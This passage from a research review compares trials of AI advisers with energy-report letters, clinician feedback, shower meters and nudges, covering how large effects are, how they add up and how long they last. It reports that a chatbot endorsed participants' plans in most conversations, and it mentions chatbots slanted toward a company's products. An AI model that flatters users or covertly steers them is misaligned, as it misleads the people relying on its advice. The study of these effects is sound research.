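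Maier and colleagues argue in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that an impressive result from a single careful study should be adjusted toward the average for its category, and adjusted further if the study is imprecise or if effects in the category vary little. For one study of reminders, this left an estimate of 0.07 with an uncertainty of 0.11. The method assumes that the new study belongs in the same category as the old ones. People who think AI removes the limits of letters would deny that a chatbot belongs in the same category as a reminder.

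### Feedback to health professionals

The effects of feedback on doctors look larger. In "audit and feedback", a health service measures how often clinicians follow recommended practice, such as when prescribing antibiotics, and tells them the result. The latest review of these trials by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, is *Audit and feedback effects on professional practice*. Across 177 studies that compared feedback with a control group, the median improvement in following recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points. If clinicians follow a guideline in 60% of cases, a typical program would raise that to 62.7%.

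The review's weighted mean is higher, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), partly because a few programs achieved large improvements, which raise a mean but hardly affect a median. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and a quarter showed an improvement of more than 8.6 points. Feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because in more than half of the groups that received it, clinicians also received some form of education.

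Here too, the typical estimate has fallen as evidence has accumulated. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* reports a median improvement of 7 points in Cochrane's 2003 review, and *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports 4.3 points in a later one that covered 140 trials. The estimate may have fallen because the programs were weaker or because the clinicians already performed better, since feedback achieves more where performance is poor. The reviewers may also have changed which results they counted.

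Unlike households, doctors follow guidelines as part of their job, often get feedback from colleagues or managers, and can change a prescription in a moment. If an AI adviser is used at work and the employer wants the change it encourages, it may resemble feedback programs for doctors more than letters to households about electricity.

### Would the effects of AI shrink too?

Estimates shrank mainly because of site selection, selective publication and weaker delivery, and the trials make it possible to tell these apart. Site selection explains much of the fall in the energy trials. Selective publication cannot explain it, because Opower gave Allcott the results of all 111 trials, and weaker delivery cannot explain it either, because the letters stayed much the same. In the nudge trials, selective publication explains most of the fall. Weaker delivery and the households' low electricity use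 probably both contributed to the low German result.

Most AI studies recruit paid volunteers online, so selection is a concern. Payment probably makes volunteers more attentive than ordinary users, but someone paid to discuss a problem may care less about it than someone who asks about their own chest pain. *Emotion Beyond Bias* notes that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favors. Paid volunteers could therefore respond either more or less strongly than ordinary users.

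Messages may add little when people are already highly motivated. In the winter of 2022 to 2023, during Europe's gas shortage, 2,598 German households signed up for a program that paid them to save gas. *Do Energy-Saving Nudges Deliver During High-Price Periods?* (Tinnefeld, Kesternich and Werthschulte, 2025) reports that these households used 32% less gas than in earlier years, after adjusting for the weather. A random half also got reminders of their plans to save gas, with advice on how to carry them out. The reminders increased the savings by about 1 percentage point, which was too little to distinguish from chance in the main tests.

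AI researchers often weight their volunteers to match the population's age, sex and education. Allcott's failed predictions suggest that this may not be enough, because researchers may not have recorded the traits that matter most. Testing an AI adviser on a random sample of its eventual users would help more.

A trial's results depend on which AI system it tests as well as which people take part. Allcott describes a similar problem in medicine, where two large trials of an operation on the neck artery admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials went well, use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Researchers who test a carefully configured version of a leading model may learn little about the advice people get from a cheaper one.

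Selective publication is at least as easy with chatbots as with letters. A researcher can change the chatbot's instructions, run the study again and write up only the version that worked. Companies can test changes on their own users and have no duty to publish the results. The risk is reduced somewhat because online studies are often large and some null results are published, such as those from Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial of hidden political persuasion. But nobody has yet assembled a complete record of trials of AI advice, including the failures, like the one the nudge units provided for their own trials.

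Weaker delivery affects some uses of AI much more than others. In the election campaign that Tadepalli describes, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to a chatbot, so persuading 10% of those who replied would have persuaded only 0.17% of those targeted. Trials with paid participants don't measure this loss. It is mostly absent when people ask for the advice, and unlike a training course for doctors, the same model can give its millionth user advice of the same quality as it gave its first.

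Choosing what to measure may cause more trouble than delivering the feedback. It is easy to ask people whether they intend to follow advice, or whether they did, but harder to find out whether their lives changed overall. In December, 77% of the German gas savers who answered surveys had bought a water-saving showerhead or planned to, but by April only 39% had one. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to go running may also give up cycling, and so get no more exercise than before.

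This evidence suggests that AI systems will usually have smaller effects in ordinary use than their average effects in studies. The size of the drop is uncertain, but the sixfold drop in the nudge trials would be a poor guess for large, well-reported studies. The drop should be largest for unrequested messages and smallest for advice that people seek out.

### When small effects add up

A 1% effect is almost invisible in one home. If the household uses 30 kWh a day, it saves just 0.3 kWh. Across a million such homes, the sum is:

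30 kWh × 0.01 × 1,000,000 homes × 365 days = 109.5 million kWh a year

The electricity saved is as much as 10,000 of those homes use in a year, and is worth $11 to $12 million at 10 to 11 cents per kWh. Sending four letters a year to every home would cost about $4 million, or 3.7 cents per kWh saved, not counting administration. With the German figures, the same $4 million would save only 16 million kWh.

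The letters' effects add up because every letter pushes people in the same direction. A chatbot might instead tell one person to turn the heating down to save money and another, who has a newborn, to turn it up.

Suppose a million households ask about heating, and each changes its electricity use by an amount δ in the direction that the chatbot recommends. If a share p of them hear that they should use less, the net saving is:

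net saving = 1,000,000 × δ × (2p − 1)

Let δ be 0.3 kWh a day, as before. If all the households are told to use less, they save 300,000 kWh a day. If 60% are told to use less and 40% to use more, the net saving is 60,000 kWh. With an even split, the net saving is zero, and a trial that compared their average electricity use with a control group's would show no effect, even though every household had followed the advice it received.

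The adviser could therefore have influenced people, and left all million households better off, even if the average were zero. To detect that influence, researchers would have to record what the adviser told each person and check whether that person did it. They could then report how many people followed the advice, but they would not have a total whose value is obvious, as it is with kilowatt-hours.

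Small effects add up when an adviser pushes many people the same way. The push could be deliberate, as when a utility offers a chatbot to help customers save energy or a company slants its chatbot toward its own products. It could also be accidental. Human advisers have biases too, but one may be too cautious and another too bold, so their errors partly cancel out. Millions of people may use the same AI model, and its errors do not cancel if they all lean the same way. If ten million people asked a chatbot whether to leave their jobs, and a bias toward caution in the model led 1% to stay when they would otherwise have left, 100,000 people would stay because of it.

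Advice that moves many people in the same direction does not always benefit them as a group. One household can save electricity without stopping its neighbors from saving too. But if a chatbot encourages thousands of people to apply for the same few jobs, they may all follow the advice without any more of them being hired.

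## Whether timing, tailoring and conversation add to the effect

AI advisers can improve on the timing, tailoring and one-way format of home energy reports, but better delivery does not always change what people do. A few trials improved one feature of the feedback and kept most of the others the same. The clearest of these trials tested the timing of feedback. They took place in showers and did not use AI.

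### Feedback while the water is running

People feel the warmth of a shower at once but cannot see the energy that heats the water. *Overcoming Salience Bias* (Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues, 2018) tested a small meter that could show them this energy use as they showered. In the study, 697 Swiss households agreed to fit the meter between the shower hose and the showerhead. For the first ten showers, every meter showed only the water temperature. From the eleventh, two treatment groups also saw the water and energy used so far, an efficiency grade from A to G, and a polar bear on an ice floe that shrank as the shower went on. The control group still saw only the temperature.

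Live feedback cut the energy and water used per shower by 22%, or about 0.59 kWh and 9.5 liters. The full effect appeared in the eleventh shower and had not faded when the study ended two months later. One treatment group could also see how much water the previous shower had used, so people who lived together could check on each other, but this made no difference.

This 22% is a share of the energy used for showering, while the 2% from home energy reports is a share of all household electricity, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Tiefenbeck and colleagues converted both into shares of all the energy a home uses. On that basis, the shower meters still saved far more, 5.0% compared with about 0.5% for home energy reports.

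The same households had also been in an earlier trial of smart meters, which gave them timely feedback on their whole home's electricity use. That feedback saved 0.2 kWh a day, compared with 1.2 kWh for the shower meter. Speed alone cannot explain the difference, since both were quick. The shower meter also measured a single activity, and people saw it while they could turn off the tap.

These households had volunteered for an energy study, which may have inflated the result. *Real-time feedback promotes energy conservation in the absence of volunteer selection bias* reports a later trial with shower meters in 265 rooms at six hotels, where the guests had not volunteered and did not pay for the energy. Live feedback still cut the energy they used in the shower by 11.4%, which is about half the Swiss effect but far more than letters achieve in homes.

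*Complementarities in Behavioral Interventions* (Fang, Goette and colleagues, 2021) tested whether live feedback could make ordinary reports more effective. The study divided 351 students in Bonn and Cologne who had their own bathrooms into four groups. One group got live feedback on water use. Another got emailed reports on the water, energy and carbon emissions of their past showers. A third got both, and the fourth got neither.

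Live feedback alone saved about 0.4 kWh per shower, or 17 to 18%, while reports alone had no detectable effect. But students who got both saved about 0.62 kWh, so the reports added 0.22 kWh when a display was there to remind students of what they had read.

The reports informed students but did not change how they showered. Students who got them estimated their own water use more accurately afterward, and in a separate survey the same information sharply raised people's estimates of the emissions.

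Fang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A person weighs the pleasure of a shower against its cost, but takes only a fraction B of the cost into account. That fraction is the product of two others, one for how much of the cost the person knows about (b₁) and one for how much attention they pay to it (b₂):

B = b₁ × b₂

Suppose someone knows about half the cost and gives it one-fifth of their full attention, so B is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A report that corrects their knowledge raises B to 0.2. A display that holds their full attention raises it to 0.5. Together they raise B to 1, a gain of 0.9, while their separate gains add up to 0.5. The combined gain is larger because information has more effect on someone who is thinking about the cost.

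Reports about showers sometimes work on their own. CAIS, a German research center, describes a trial with 570 households in which reports comparing people's showers cut consumption by about 9%. Fang's students paid a flat fee for utilities, so shorter showers saved them no money, which may partly explain why their reports had no effect.

An AI adviser can answer quickly but still miss the moment when the advice would be useful. Someone who asks a chatbot at lunch how to save energy gets an answer in seconds, but their next shower may be eighteen hours away. By then the advice is about as timely as an emailed report. A chatbot's timing is best when people consult it in the middle of a decision, for instance while filling in a form.

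### Feedback that nobody opens

A shower display turns on automatically in front of the person showering, but most digital feedback has to compete for attention. A large trial in Vietnam shows how much that can matter. *Scaling Low-Cost Digital Interventions* (Garg, Ko and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, run with the electricity company in Hanoi, where the price per unit rises in six steps as a household uses more during the month. The researchers drew a random sample of 45,000 customers who already had the company's app and divided them into three equal groups. The app's home screen showed one group the price step their household had reached and another group their bill so far, on a gauge that turned from blue to red. The control group could look up their daily use, as before.

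Neither display reduced electricity use on average, and the trial was large enough to rule out a cut of even 1%. The feedback was up to date, personal and about money, but it did not make people more likely to open the app. Households that already checked the app regularly checked it slightly more often when it displayed prices, and they may have used a little less electricity late in the month, when their prices were highest.

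The average effect of such a display is roughly the share of people who look at it multiplied by the effect on those who do. If 10% of customers look regularly and cut their use by 3%, the average cut is 0.3%, which is too small to detect even in this trial. Better content raises only the effect on people who look. The control group could also already see its own consumption, so the trial tested an improvement to existing feedback rather than the effect of having feedback at all.

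This supports the prediction that unsolicited messages have small effects, but it is weaker evidence about advice people seek out.

### Advice written for one student

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an AI-written energy report, described in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*. They sent weekly messages for five weeks to 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One group got a link to a text report on their electricity and hot-water use, with a comparison to similar students. A second group got the same report as an image in the chat. A third got the image along with advice that a language model had written for each student.

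The system based its advice on a student's survey answers, recent consumption, earlier suggestions and any replies. It searched a library drawn from 3,219 public documents on saving energy and water, generated further ideas, and selected the ones that seemed most feasible and useful. Each message described the action in an everyday situation, such as an evening shower, and gave the likely saving in familiar terms. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it went out.

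Rooms in the AI group used an average of 2.03 kWh of electricity a day, about 21% less than the 2.58 kWh in the text group. Turning the report into an image made almost no difference to electricity use. The AI group also used 3.6 liters less hot water a day than the text group and 1.0 liter less than the image group, but either difference could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also report that electricity use fell by 32.4% from its earlier level in the AI group and by 14.1% in the text group. Every group got messages, so nobody knows how much use would have changed with the season anyway. Only the difference between the groups measures an effect, so the 14.1% fall is not the effect of ordinary feedback.

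The advice saved 0.56 kWh per room per day, slightly less than the 0.6 kWh a day that a home energy report saves in a typical US home. The percentage saving is about ten times as large because a dormitory room uses less than a tenth as much electricity as the home. Saving that much in one room is still impressive, given how little the German letters saved in homes that used more electricity.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.014 implies a standard error of about 0.23 kWh, so the true saving could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.0 kWh, or 4 to 39% of the text group's use. In a trial this small, an estimate has to reach about 0.45 kWh, or 17%, to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 5%, any significant estimate would be more than three times as large as the true effect.

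The students took the numbers from meters and bills and typed them into the chatbot themselves. Weekly checks flagged fewer than 1% of the electricity entries that could be compared, and a pilot study had found no systematic errors. Missing or invalid entries were a bigger problem, leaving only 169 of the 233 students in the electricity analysis. The share left out was similar in each group, and the result held when Li and colleagues accounted for the missing students in several ways.

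It is harder to tell how much the AI contributed. The text and image groups got no tips, whereas home energy reports have always included some. A printed list of tips for dormitory rooms might have saved as much energy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of tailoring, weekly updating and novelty.

They suggest that the advice worked because it turned a vague wish to save energy into a plan for when and how to do it. About 19% of the content in the AI messages was about planning, compared with 0.4% in the other messages. But similar advice added little for the German gas savers, perhaps because they had already cut their use so much.

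Students also engaged more with the AI messages. Nearly 70% of that group opened at least one report and replied at least once, compared with 57 to 58% in the other groups. However, the messages cost about $8 per student to produce and saved about $2 in utility bills. Cheaper models could now do the same work.

### The same recommendation with different arguments

A trial can isolate the effect of tailoring by keeping the recommendation fixed. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three anonymous drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. The stocks were about equally attractive, so no ranking was correct.

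For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their demographic details and values, while keeping the evidence and recommendation the same. Of these participants, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Rahman and colleagues separately matched the AI's manner of speaking to the user's personality, but this had no reliable effect on the rankings.

The effect was much smaller in the UK AI Security Institute's trial, where people received advice about their own lives. Luettgau and colleagues found that 77.7% of participants whose chatbot had their personal details from the start later said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot did not.

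One reason for the difference may be that a ranking on a screen, especially of three equally good stocks, is easier to change than a job or a habit. Another possible reason is that people in the UK trial talked to the chatbot for 20 minutes. A user who says they work nights and have two small children has given the chatbot the most useful information, so it can do much of the tailoring without a profile.

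Luettgau and colleagues think their 4-point gain could be a lower bound, because commercial chatbots may remember dozens of earlier conversations. That is plausible, but the gain would grow only if the extra information improved the advice. The large UK study that Simon cites found that personal information made little difference to how persuasive a chatbot was about politics.

### What conversation adds

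A trial of whether conversation matters should give both groups the same information and let only one ask questions. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, came close to this with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas. Homeowners there can appeal their property tax if they think it is too high. Every household got a website with personalized information, filing instructions and evidence to support an appeal. A random half also got an AI chatbot on the site.

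The chatbot raised the share of households that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, a gain of 9.1 percentage points. About 78% of households with access to it used it. If it had no effect on the rest, the gain among users was about 11.7 points (9.1 / 0.78).

This is good evidence that conversation can add to the effect of information that is already personalized. Holz and colleagues conclude from the transcripts and click records that the chatbot mostly helped people judge what the information meant for them and decide whether to act. For example, an owner who sees the sale prices of similar houses on a web page may still wonder whether a neighbor's newer kitchen makes that house a poor comparison.

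The size of the gain is less certain. With about 320 households in each group, a simple calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 1 to 17 points. Some people who filed on their own might otherwise have hired an agent, in which case total appeals rose by less than 9.1 points. The households had also agreed to take part and stood to save money.

Conversation made no such difference to donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

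Participants rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It wrote about eight times as many words and gave more facts and reasons. But average donations were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

The advice may still have affected donations. Compared with no advice, the data are consistent with anything from a £10 fall in donations to a £1 rise. Increases and decreases could also have canceled out, since the AI had no instructions to push donations in either direction.

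The model seems to have gone along with what people already wanted. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. It endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

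The results of the two trials are consistent if conversation mainly removes obstacles. Many Texas homeowners wanted a lower tax bill but were unsure whether they had a case, and a chatbot could help with that. Someone sharing a prize only has to decide how generous to be, and an adviser that agrees with them gives them little reason to change their mind.

### Why the results do not fit on one scale

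The highest figure from the AI trials is self-reported. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Among those who got advice on these topics, 75.6% later said they had followed it. The control group talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions.

The 75.6% figure means little by itself, because most people in the control group, who chatted about their hobbies, also said they followed the advice. People reported following advice about problems more often than advice about hobbies, by 16 points, but that gap does not show how many did something they would not have done anyway. Someone the chatbot told to call their sister may already have been about to call her.

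A better comparison would have the chatbot write recommendations for everyone but show them to only half. Researchers could then ask everyone whether they had done the recommended things. If 75% of those who saw their recommendations had done them, compared with 60% of those who hadn't seen theirs, the advice would have raised the share by 15 percentage points. This would still rely on what people report, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may misremember or say what they think the researchers want to hear.

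The outcomes in the AI trials differ in kind as well as in size:

| Trial | AI group compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Usage report without advice | Electricity used per room, from meter readings | 2.03 vs. 2.58 kWh a day |
| Holz and colleagues | Same website without a chatbot | Filed a tax appeal without an agent | 50.5% vs. 41.4% |
| Maier and colleagues | No advice | Donation from a possible £97 prize | £25.8 vs. £30.4 |
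| Rahman and colleagues | Same recommendation, not tailored | Reconsidered a ranking of stocks | 59.2% vs. 35.0% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chat about hobbies | Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% vs. 59.5% |

Cohen's d divides an effect by the spread of the outcome, which might seem to put these results on a common scale. It is about 0.33 for the self-reports, 0.25 for the dormitory trial (electricity and hot water together), 0.18 for the tax appeals and 0.036 for US home energy reports. On this scale, the effect of AI advice looks five to nine times as large as that of the home energy letters.

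But the dormitory advice and the US letters saved nearly the same amount of electricity. The letters score much lower mainly because US homes vary far more in size and equipment than dormitory rooms do, which makes the spread larger. For self-reports, the spread reflects how people answer a yes-or-no question, not how much they changed, since someone who took one walk and someone who took up running can both say yes.

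Intentions are no easier to turn into behavior. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that the same team ran at a university before the dormitory trial. About 1,400 students gave usable answers about how willing they were to save water and energy. Those who saw an example of an ordinary usage report scored 3.79 out of 5, and those who saw one with AI tips scored 3.93. The team says the tips made the report 88.6% more effective, which means that they added nearly as much to willingness as the report alone had, and the report's effect was small.

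A reader of the survey would have expected very little from the dormitory trial, but the measured difference was large. Stated intentions can also overestimate the effect on behavior. Li and colleagues cite a trial in which chatbot conversations raised parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV, but the increase was gone after 45 days and no more parents reported getting their children vaccinated. We can't predict behavior by reducing stated intentions by a fixed amount, because the gap depends on how hard the action is and whether something later prompts people to take it.

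People's opinion of an adviser is an equally poor guide to its influence. In the donation trial, participants admired the AI but gave about the same amount. In the stock trial, tailored arguments changed rankings but not people's ratings of the AI's quality or trustworthiness, although people did notice that it had influenced them more. A company that tracked only user satisfaction could therefore miss a large influence or infer one that didn't exist.

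The measured outcomes deserve the most weight, though each covers only a narrow behavior. The tax trial is the best evidence that conversation adds to written information, and the shower trials are the best evidence on timing. The dormitory trial is promising evidence for tailoring, but it was too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and it needs to be repeated with ordinary tips as the comparison.

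### When the system acts instead

All these advisers rely on the user to act on the advice. The effects can be much larger when the system acts for the user. In *AI in Charge*, Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues studied an electricity plan in which customers plug in their electric cars and an AI system schedules the charging for hours when power is cheap. Over more than a year, the plan cut household electricity demand during peak hours by 42%.

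The researchers could not make anyone join the plan, but they could still estimate its effect by randomizing the payments they offered for joining. Suppose a larger payment raises enrollment by 10 percentage points and lowers the whole group's average peak demand by 4.2%. If the payment affects demand only by getting people to join, the plan cut peak demand by 4.2% / 0.10, or 42%, among those who joined because of the larger payment.

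The 42% is not comparable with the 2% from home energy reports because it covers only peak hours, and the plan moved charging to other times rather than reducing it. Evison (2025) reports in *AI-managed EV charging ‘could save £650’ on bills* that all the car charging moved to off-peak hours and households saved up to £650. Most drivers do not care when their car charges as long as it is ready when they need it, whereas taking shorter showers requires some willpower every day.

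Once people had joined, they mostly left the system alone. GB News reports that the system managed 97.7% of electricity consumption and that more than half the households never overrode it. The trial does not show how much of the effect required AI, because the plan combined automation with cheaper electricity, and a simple timer can also move charging to the night.

Delegation still depends on people choosing to sign up. Peninsula Clean Energy's *EV Managed Charging Pilot Final Report* reports that even an offer of $40 a month persuaded only 10.6% of drivers to enroll in its Californian pilot. If a program with that enrollment cut peak demand by 42% in each participating home, the average cut across all the homes it approached would be about 4.5%. The Californian program could not have cut demand that much, because most of the drivers who joined were already avoiding peak hours.

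## How long the change lasts

An AI system that schedules car charging keeps shifting the load as long as the owner leaves it on, but advice works only while people keep acting on it. Most trials end too soon to show how long that lasts. The home energy report trials are an exception, because some utilities stopped mailing the reports to randomly chosen households but kept reading their meters.

### The first letters

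Allcott and Rogers followed 234,000 households in the three longest-running Opower programs, which began between early 2008 and early 2009. After about two years, about 36,000 of the households getting reports, chosen at random, stopped receiving them, while about 71,000 continued to. The other 127,000 were a control group that never received reports. The data run until spring 2013, two to three years after the dropped group's last reports.

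One of the three utilities, in the Northwest, had meters that recorded electricity use every day. It also mailed each month's reports all at once, so Allcott and Rogers could estimate when the reports arrived and look at how much electricity households used in the following days.

Households responded quickly to each of the first four letters, saving about 0.19 kWh a day more in the week after its likely arrival than in the week before. That is about what three 60-watt bulbs use in an hour. The response peaked about ten days after the letter came and then shrank. Among households that got letters quarterly, nearly all of the extra saving had disappeared after 80 days, just before the next letter.

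Allcott and Rogers call this pattern "action and backsliding". If the quarterly group had kept up its response to each of the first four letters, its saving would have reached 0.79 kWh a day (4 × 0.197). Its actual saving just before the fifth letter was 0.35 kWh. The monthly group, which had less time to slide back between letters, reached 0.52 kWh out of a possible 0.74.

The estimates adjust for temperature, so weather does not explain the cycle. Conditions peculiar to late 2008 do not explain it either, because a second set of homes, which began getting letters in 2011, showed a similar pattern.

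From the fifth letter on, the immediate response was less than a fifth as large, but households' overall saving was larger in the second year than in the first at all three sites. This suggests that households had not lost interest, and that the later letters added to a saving that had become much steadier. In the quarterly group, each later letter added roughly 0.04 kWh to the daily saving, or 0.15 kWh over a year of four letters. When letters stopped at the same site, the daily saving shrank by about 0.11 kWh a year. Even these small responses could therefore have been enough to maintain the saving, although the estimate of 0.04 is imprecise.

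### After the letters stopped

The second random draw makes it possible to compare the dropped households with the control group, to see how much of the effect lasted after the letters stopped, and with the continued households, to see what further letters added. The savings below are in kWh per household per day.

| | Upper Midwest | Northwest | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second year, everyone still getting letters | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
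| Later years, letters stopped | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Later years, letters continued | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Yearly loss once letters stopped | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

After the letters stopped, the saving shrank by about 10 to 20% a year, four to eight times slower than it had between the early letters. But households that kept getting letters saved 50 to 60% more than those that had been dropped, so continuing the letters after two years still increased the saving.

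Suppose the average home saves 0.8 kWh a day when the letters stop and loses 15% of that starting amount each year. After three years, it saves:

0.8 × (1 − 3 × 0.15) = 0.44 kWh a day

The saving averages 0.62 kWh a day over the three years, or about 680 kWh in total. This assumes, as Allcott and Rogers do in their estimates, that the saving falls in a straight line. If it instead shrank each year by 15% of what remained, it would still be 0.8 × 0.85³, or 0.49 kWh a day, after three years. The two assumptions give similar answers over three years, but a straight-line decline would end the saving before the end of the seventh year, while the percentage decline would leave a fifth of it after ten.

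Households that stopped getting letters after two years had each saved 1,004 to 1,487 kWh by the end of the data, nearly 60% of it after their last letter. Before this study, regulators typically assumed that the saving ended with the last letter, which would have put it at 405 to 628 kWh per household. The actual cost per kWh saved was less than half of what they would have calculated.

Allcott and Rogers estimate that repeated letters save more energy per dollar than a single letter. A single letter, costing $1, would save about 23 kWh before its effect disappeared. A two-year program would cost 17 to 19 times as much and save 43 to 76 times as much energy. No group received only one letter, so the single-letter estimate assumes that the early backsliding would have continued in a straight line. The backsliding would have to be much slower than that for a single letter to save as much energy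 per dollar as the two-year program.

### Reminders, habits and equipment

The letters could have worked in several ways, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | While letters continue | After letters stop | If the household moves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Saving jumps after each letter, then slides back | Saving disappears within months | Nothing stays with the house |
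| Habit | Saving builds up with repetition | Saving fades slowly | Saving leaves with the household |
| Equipment | Saving grows with each purchase | Saving lasts as long as the equipment | Saving stays with the house |

The backsliding does not fit the simpler explanation that the letters gave people information and they changed their behavior permanently. Few people would forget how to save electricity within two weeks. The backsliding also usually began before a household could have seen the result on its bill, which makes it less likely that people tried the tips and decided they were not worth the trouble.

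Reminders explain the first few months well, but they don't explain why savings that shrank within weeks in the first year took years to fade later. Households must have formed habits or acquired equipment in the meantime.

Large purchases account for very little of the saving. Utilities record the rebates they pay for efficient appliances, insulation and heating systems. At the Southwest site, 48 per 1,000 treated households took part in a rebate program, compared with 44 per 1,000 control households. Allcott and Rogers calculate that this difference explains less than 2% of the saving. However, the records exclude anything people bought without claiming a rebate, such as light bulbs or a window air conditioner.

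Sussman and colleagues cite an evaluation of Sacramento's program that attributed about 40% of the savings to efficient equipment. Both findings can be true only if households bought most of that equipment without rebates. Otherwise, at least one is badly wrong for programs of this kind.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing homes whose original occupants got letters with control homes, after new people have moved into both. The original occupants take their habits with them but leave the insulation behind. Suppose they saved 0.6 kWh a day, and the homes still use 0.2 kWh a day less than control homes under new occupants, who never got a letter. Equipment would then account for about a third of the saving and habits for most of the rest. Allcott and Rogers stopped counting a home's electricity use on the day the household moved, so their data can't be used to separate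 the two explanations.

The distinction matters for AI advisers because they can affect both habits and purchases. Advice to buy a more efficient refrigerator has to work only once, while advice to switch off the lights has to work every evening.

### Longer records from other utilities

Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington State, has been mailing reports to one group of households since 2008. When evaluators reanalyzed the data in 2022, the group still had more than 9,000 households, and they used 1.3% less electricity than the control group. Because these households were still getting the reports, the result shows that the reports can keep working for about 14 years, but not that the effect would last if the reports stopped.

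Sussman and colleagues say that savings, once built up, stay at about the same level for as long as letters continue. The 1.3% figure for the Puget Sound group is weak support for that. At the sites in Allcott and Rogers's study, households that kept receiving letters were saving about 3% in the third to fifth years. If the Puget Sound group started at a similar level, it has lost more than half of its saving while still receiving letters.

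Eight years after another Puget Sound group stopped getting letters, it still had 18% of its electricity saving and 62% of its gas saving. The electricity figure fits a yearly loss of either 10% of the original saving or 19% of whatever remained. Both rates are within Allcott and Rogers's range. This may not independently confirm their results, because one of their unnamed sites is also a northwestern program that began in 2008 and could be the same one.

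In Pennsylvania the savings disappeared sooner, mainly because they were smaller to begin with. They fell by about 0.05 percentage points a month and were gone after 20 to 34 months, which implies that they started at 1 to 1.7%. That is a loss of 0.6 points a year, about the same as the fastest loss in Allcott and Rogers's study. Savings of 1% should therefore not be expected to last the five to ten years that Allcott and Rogers projected for the savings in their study.

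### Teaching skills instead of nudging

If habits and know-how make a change last, teaching people how to save energy might work better than showing them what their neighbors use. Psychologists call this kind of teaching a boost. *Boosting vs. nudging sustainable energy consumption* (Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff, 2023) compared the two approaches over 29 weeks in student dormitories.

One group of students saw a graph of their own consumption beside the other participants' average, and could sign a pledge to save 10%. A second group had QR code stickers on the stove, refrigerator and bathroom door. Scanning a code brought up a new tip for that appliance each week. A third group got only a table of their own consumption and a list of links to advice.

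The students who learned skills used an average of 430 kWh of electricity, compared with 480 kWh in the information-only group and 562 kWh in the nudged group. Only the difference between the skills and nudged groups was statistically significant. Hot-water use did not differ significantly among the groups. Electricity use in the nudged group fell for about two months and then rose again, while in the skills group it stayed low and fell further near the end of the study.

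That is the pattern one would expect if skills last longer than nudges, but the trial is weak evidence that they do. The final sample included only 65 of the 98 students who signed up, and Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff had no record of anyone's consumption before the trial. The skills group already used significantly less than the nudged group in the first four weeks, when its members had seen few of the tips, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The skills group also did no better on the final quiz about saving energy. And because both programs ran until the last week, the trial could not show what students would have done without them.

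### How long the effects of AI last

Most AI trials measure their outcome within minutes or weeks. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, for example, the follow-up came after two to three weeks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, up to ten months after a conversation.

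Their first three experiments were about opinions. Each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI systems changed opinions more than every group of people they competed with, beating ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6. Even after the debaters had practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, it was still 4.1 points ahead. The lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume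 of information it gave, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them.

A fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

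In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back. About two thirds of the people from the opinion experiments responded, typically ten months after their conversation, though some responded after five.

| | Immediately | At follow-up | 95% range at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Effect of human persuaders on opinions | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

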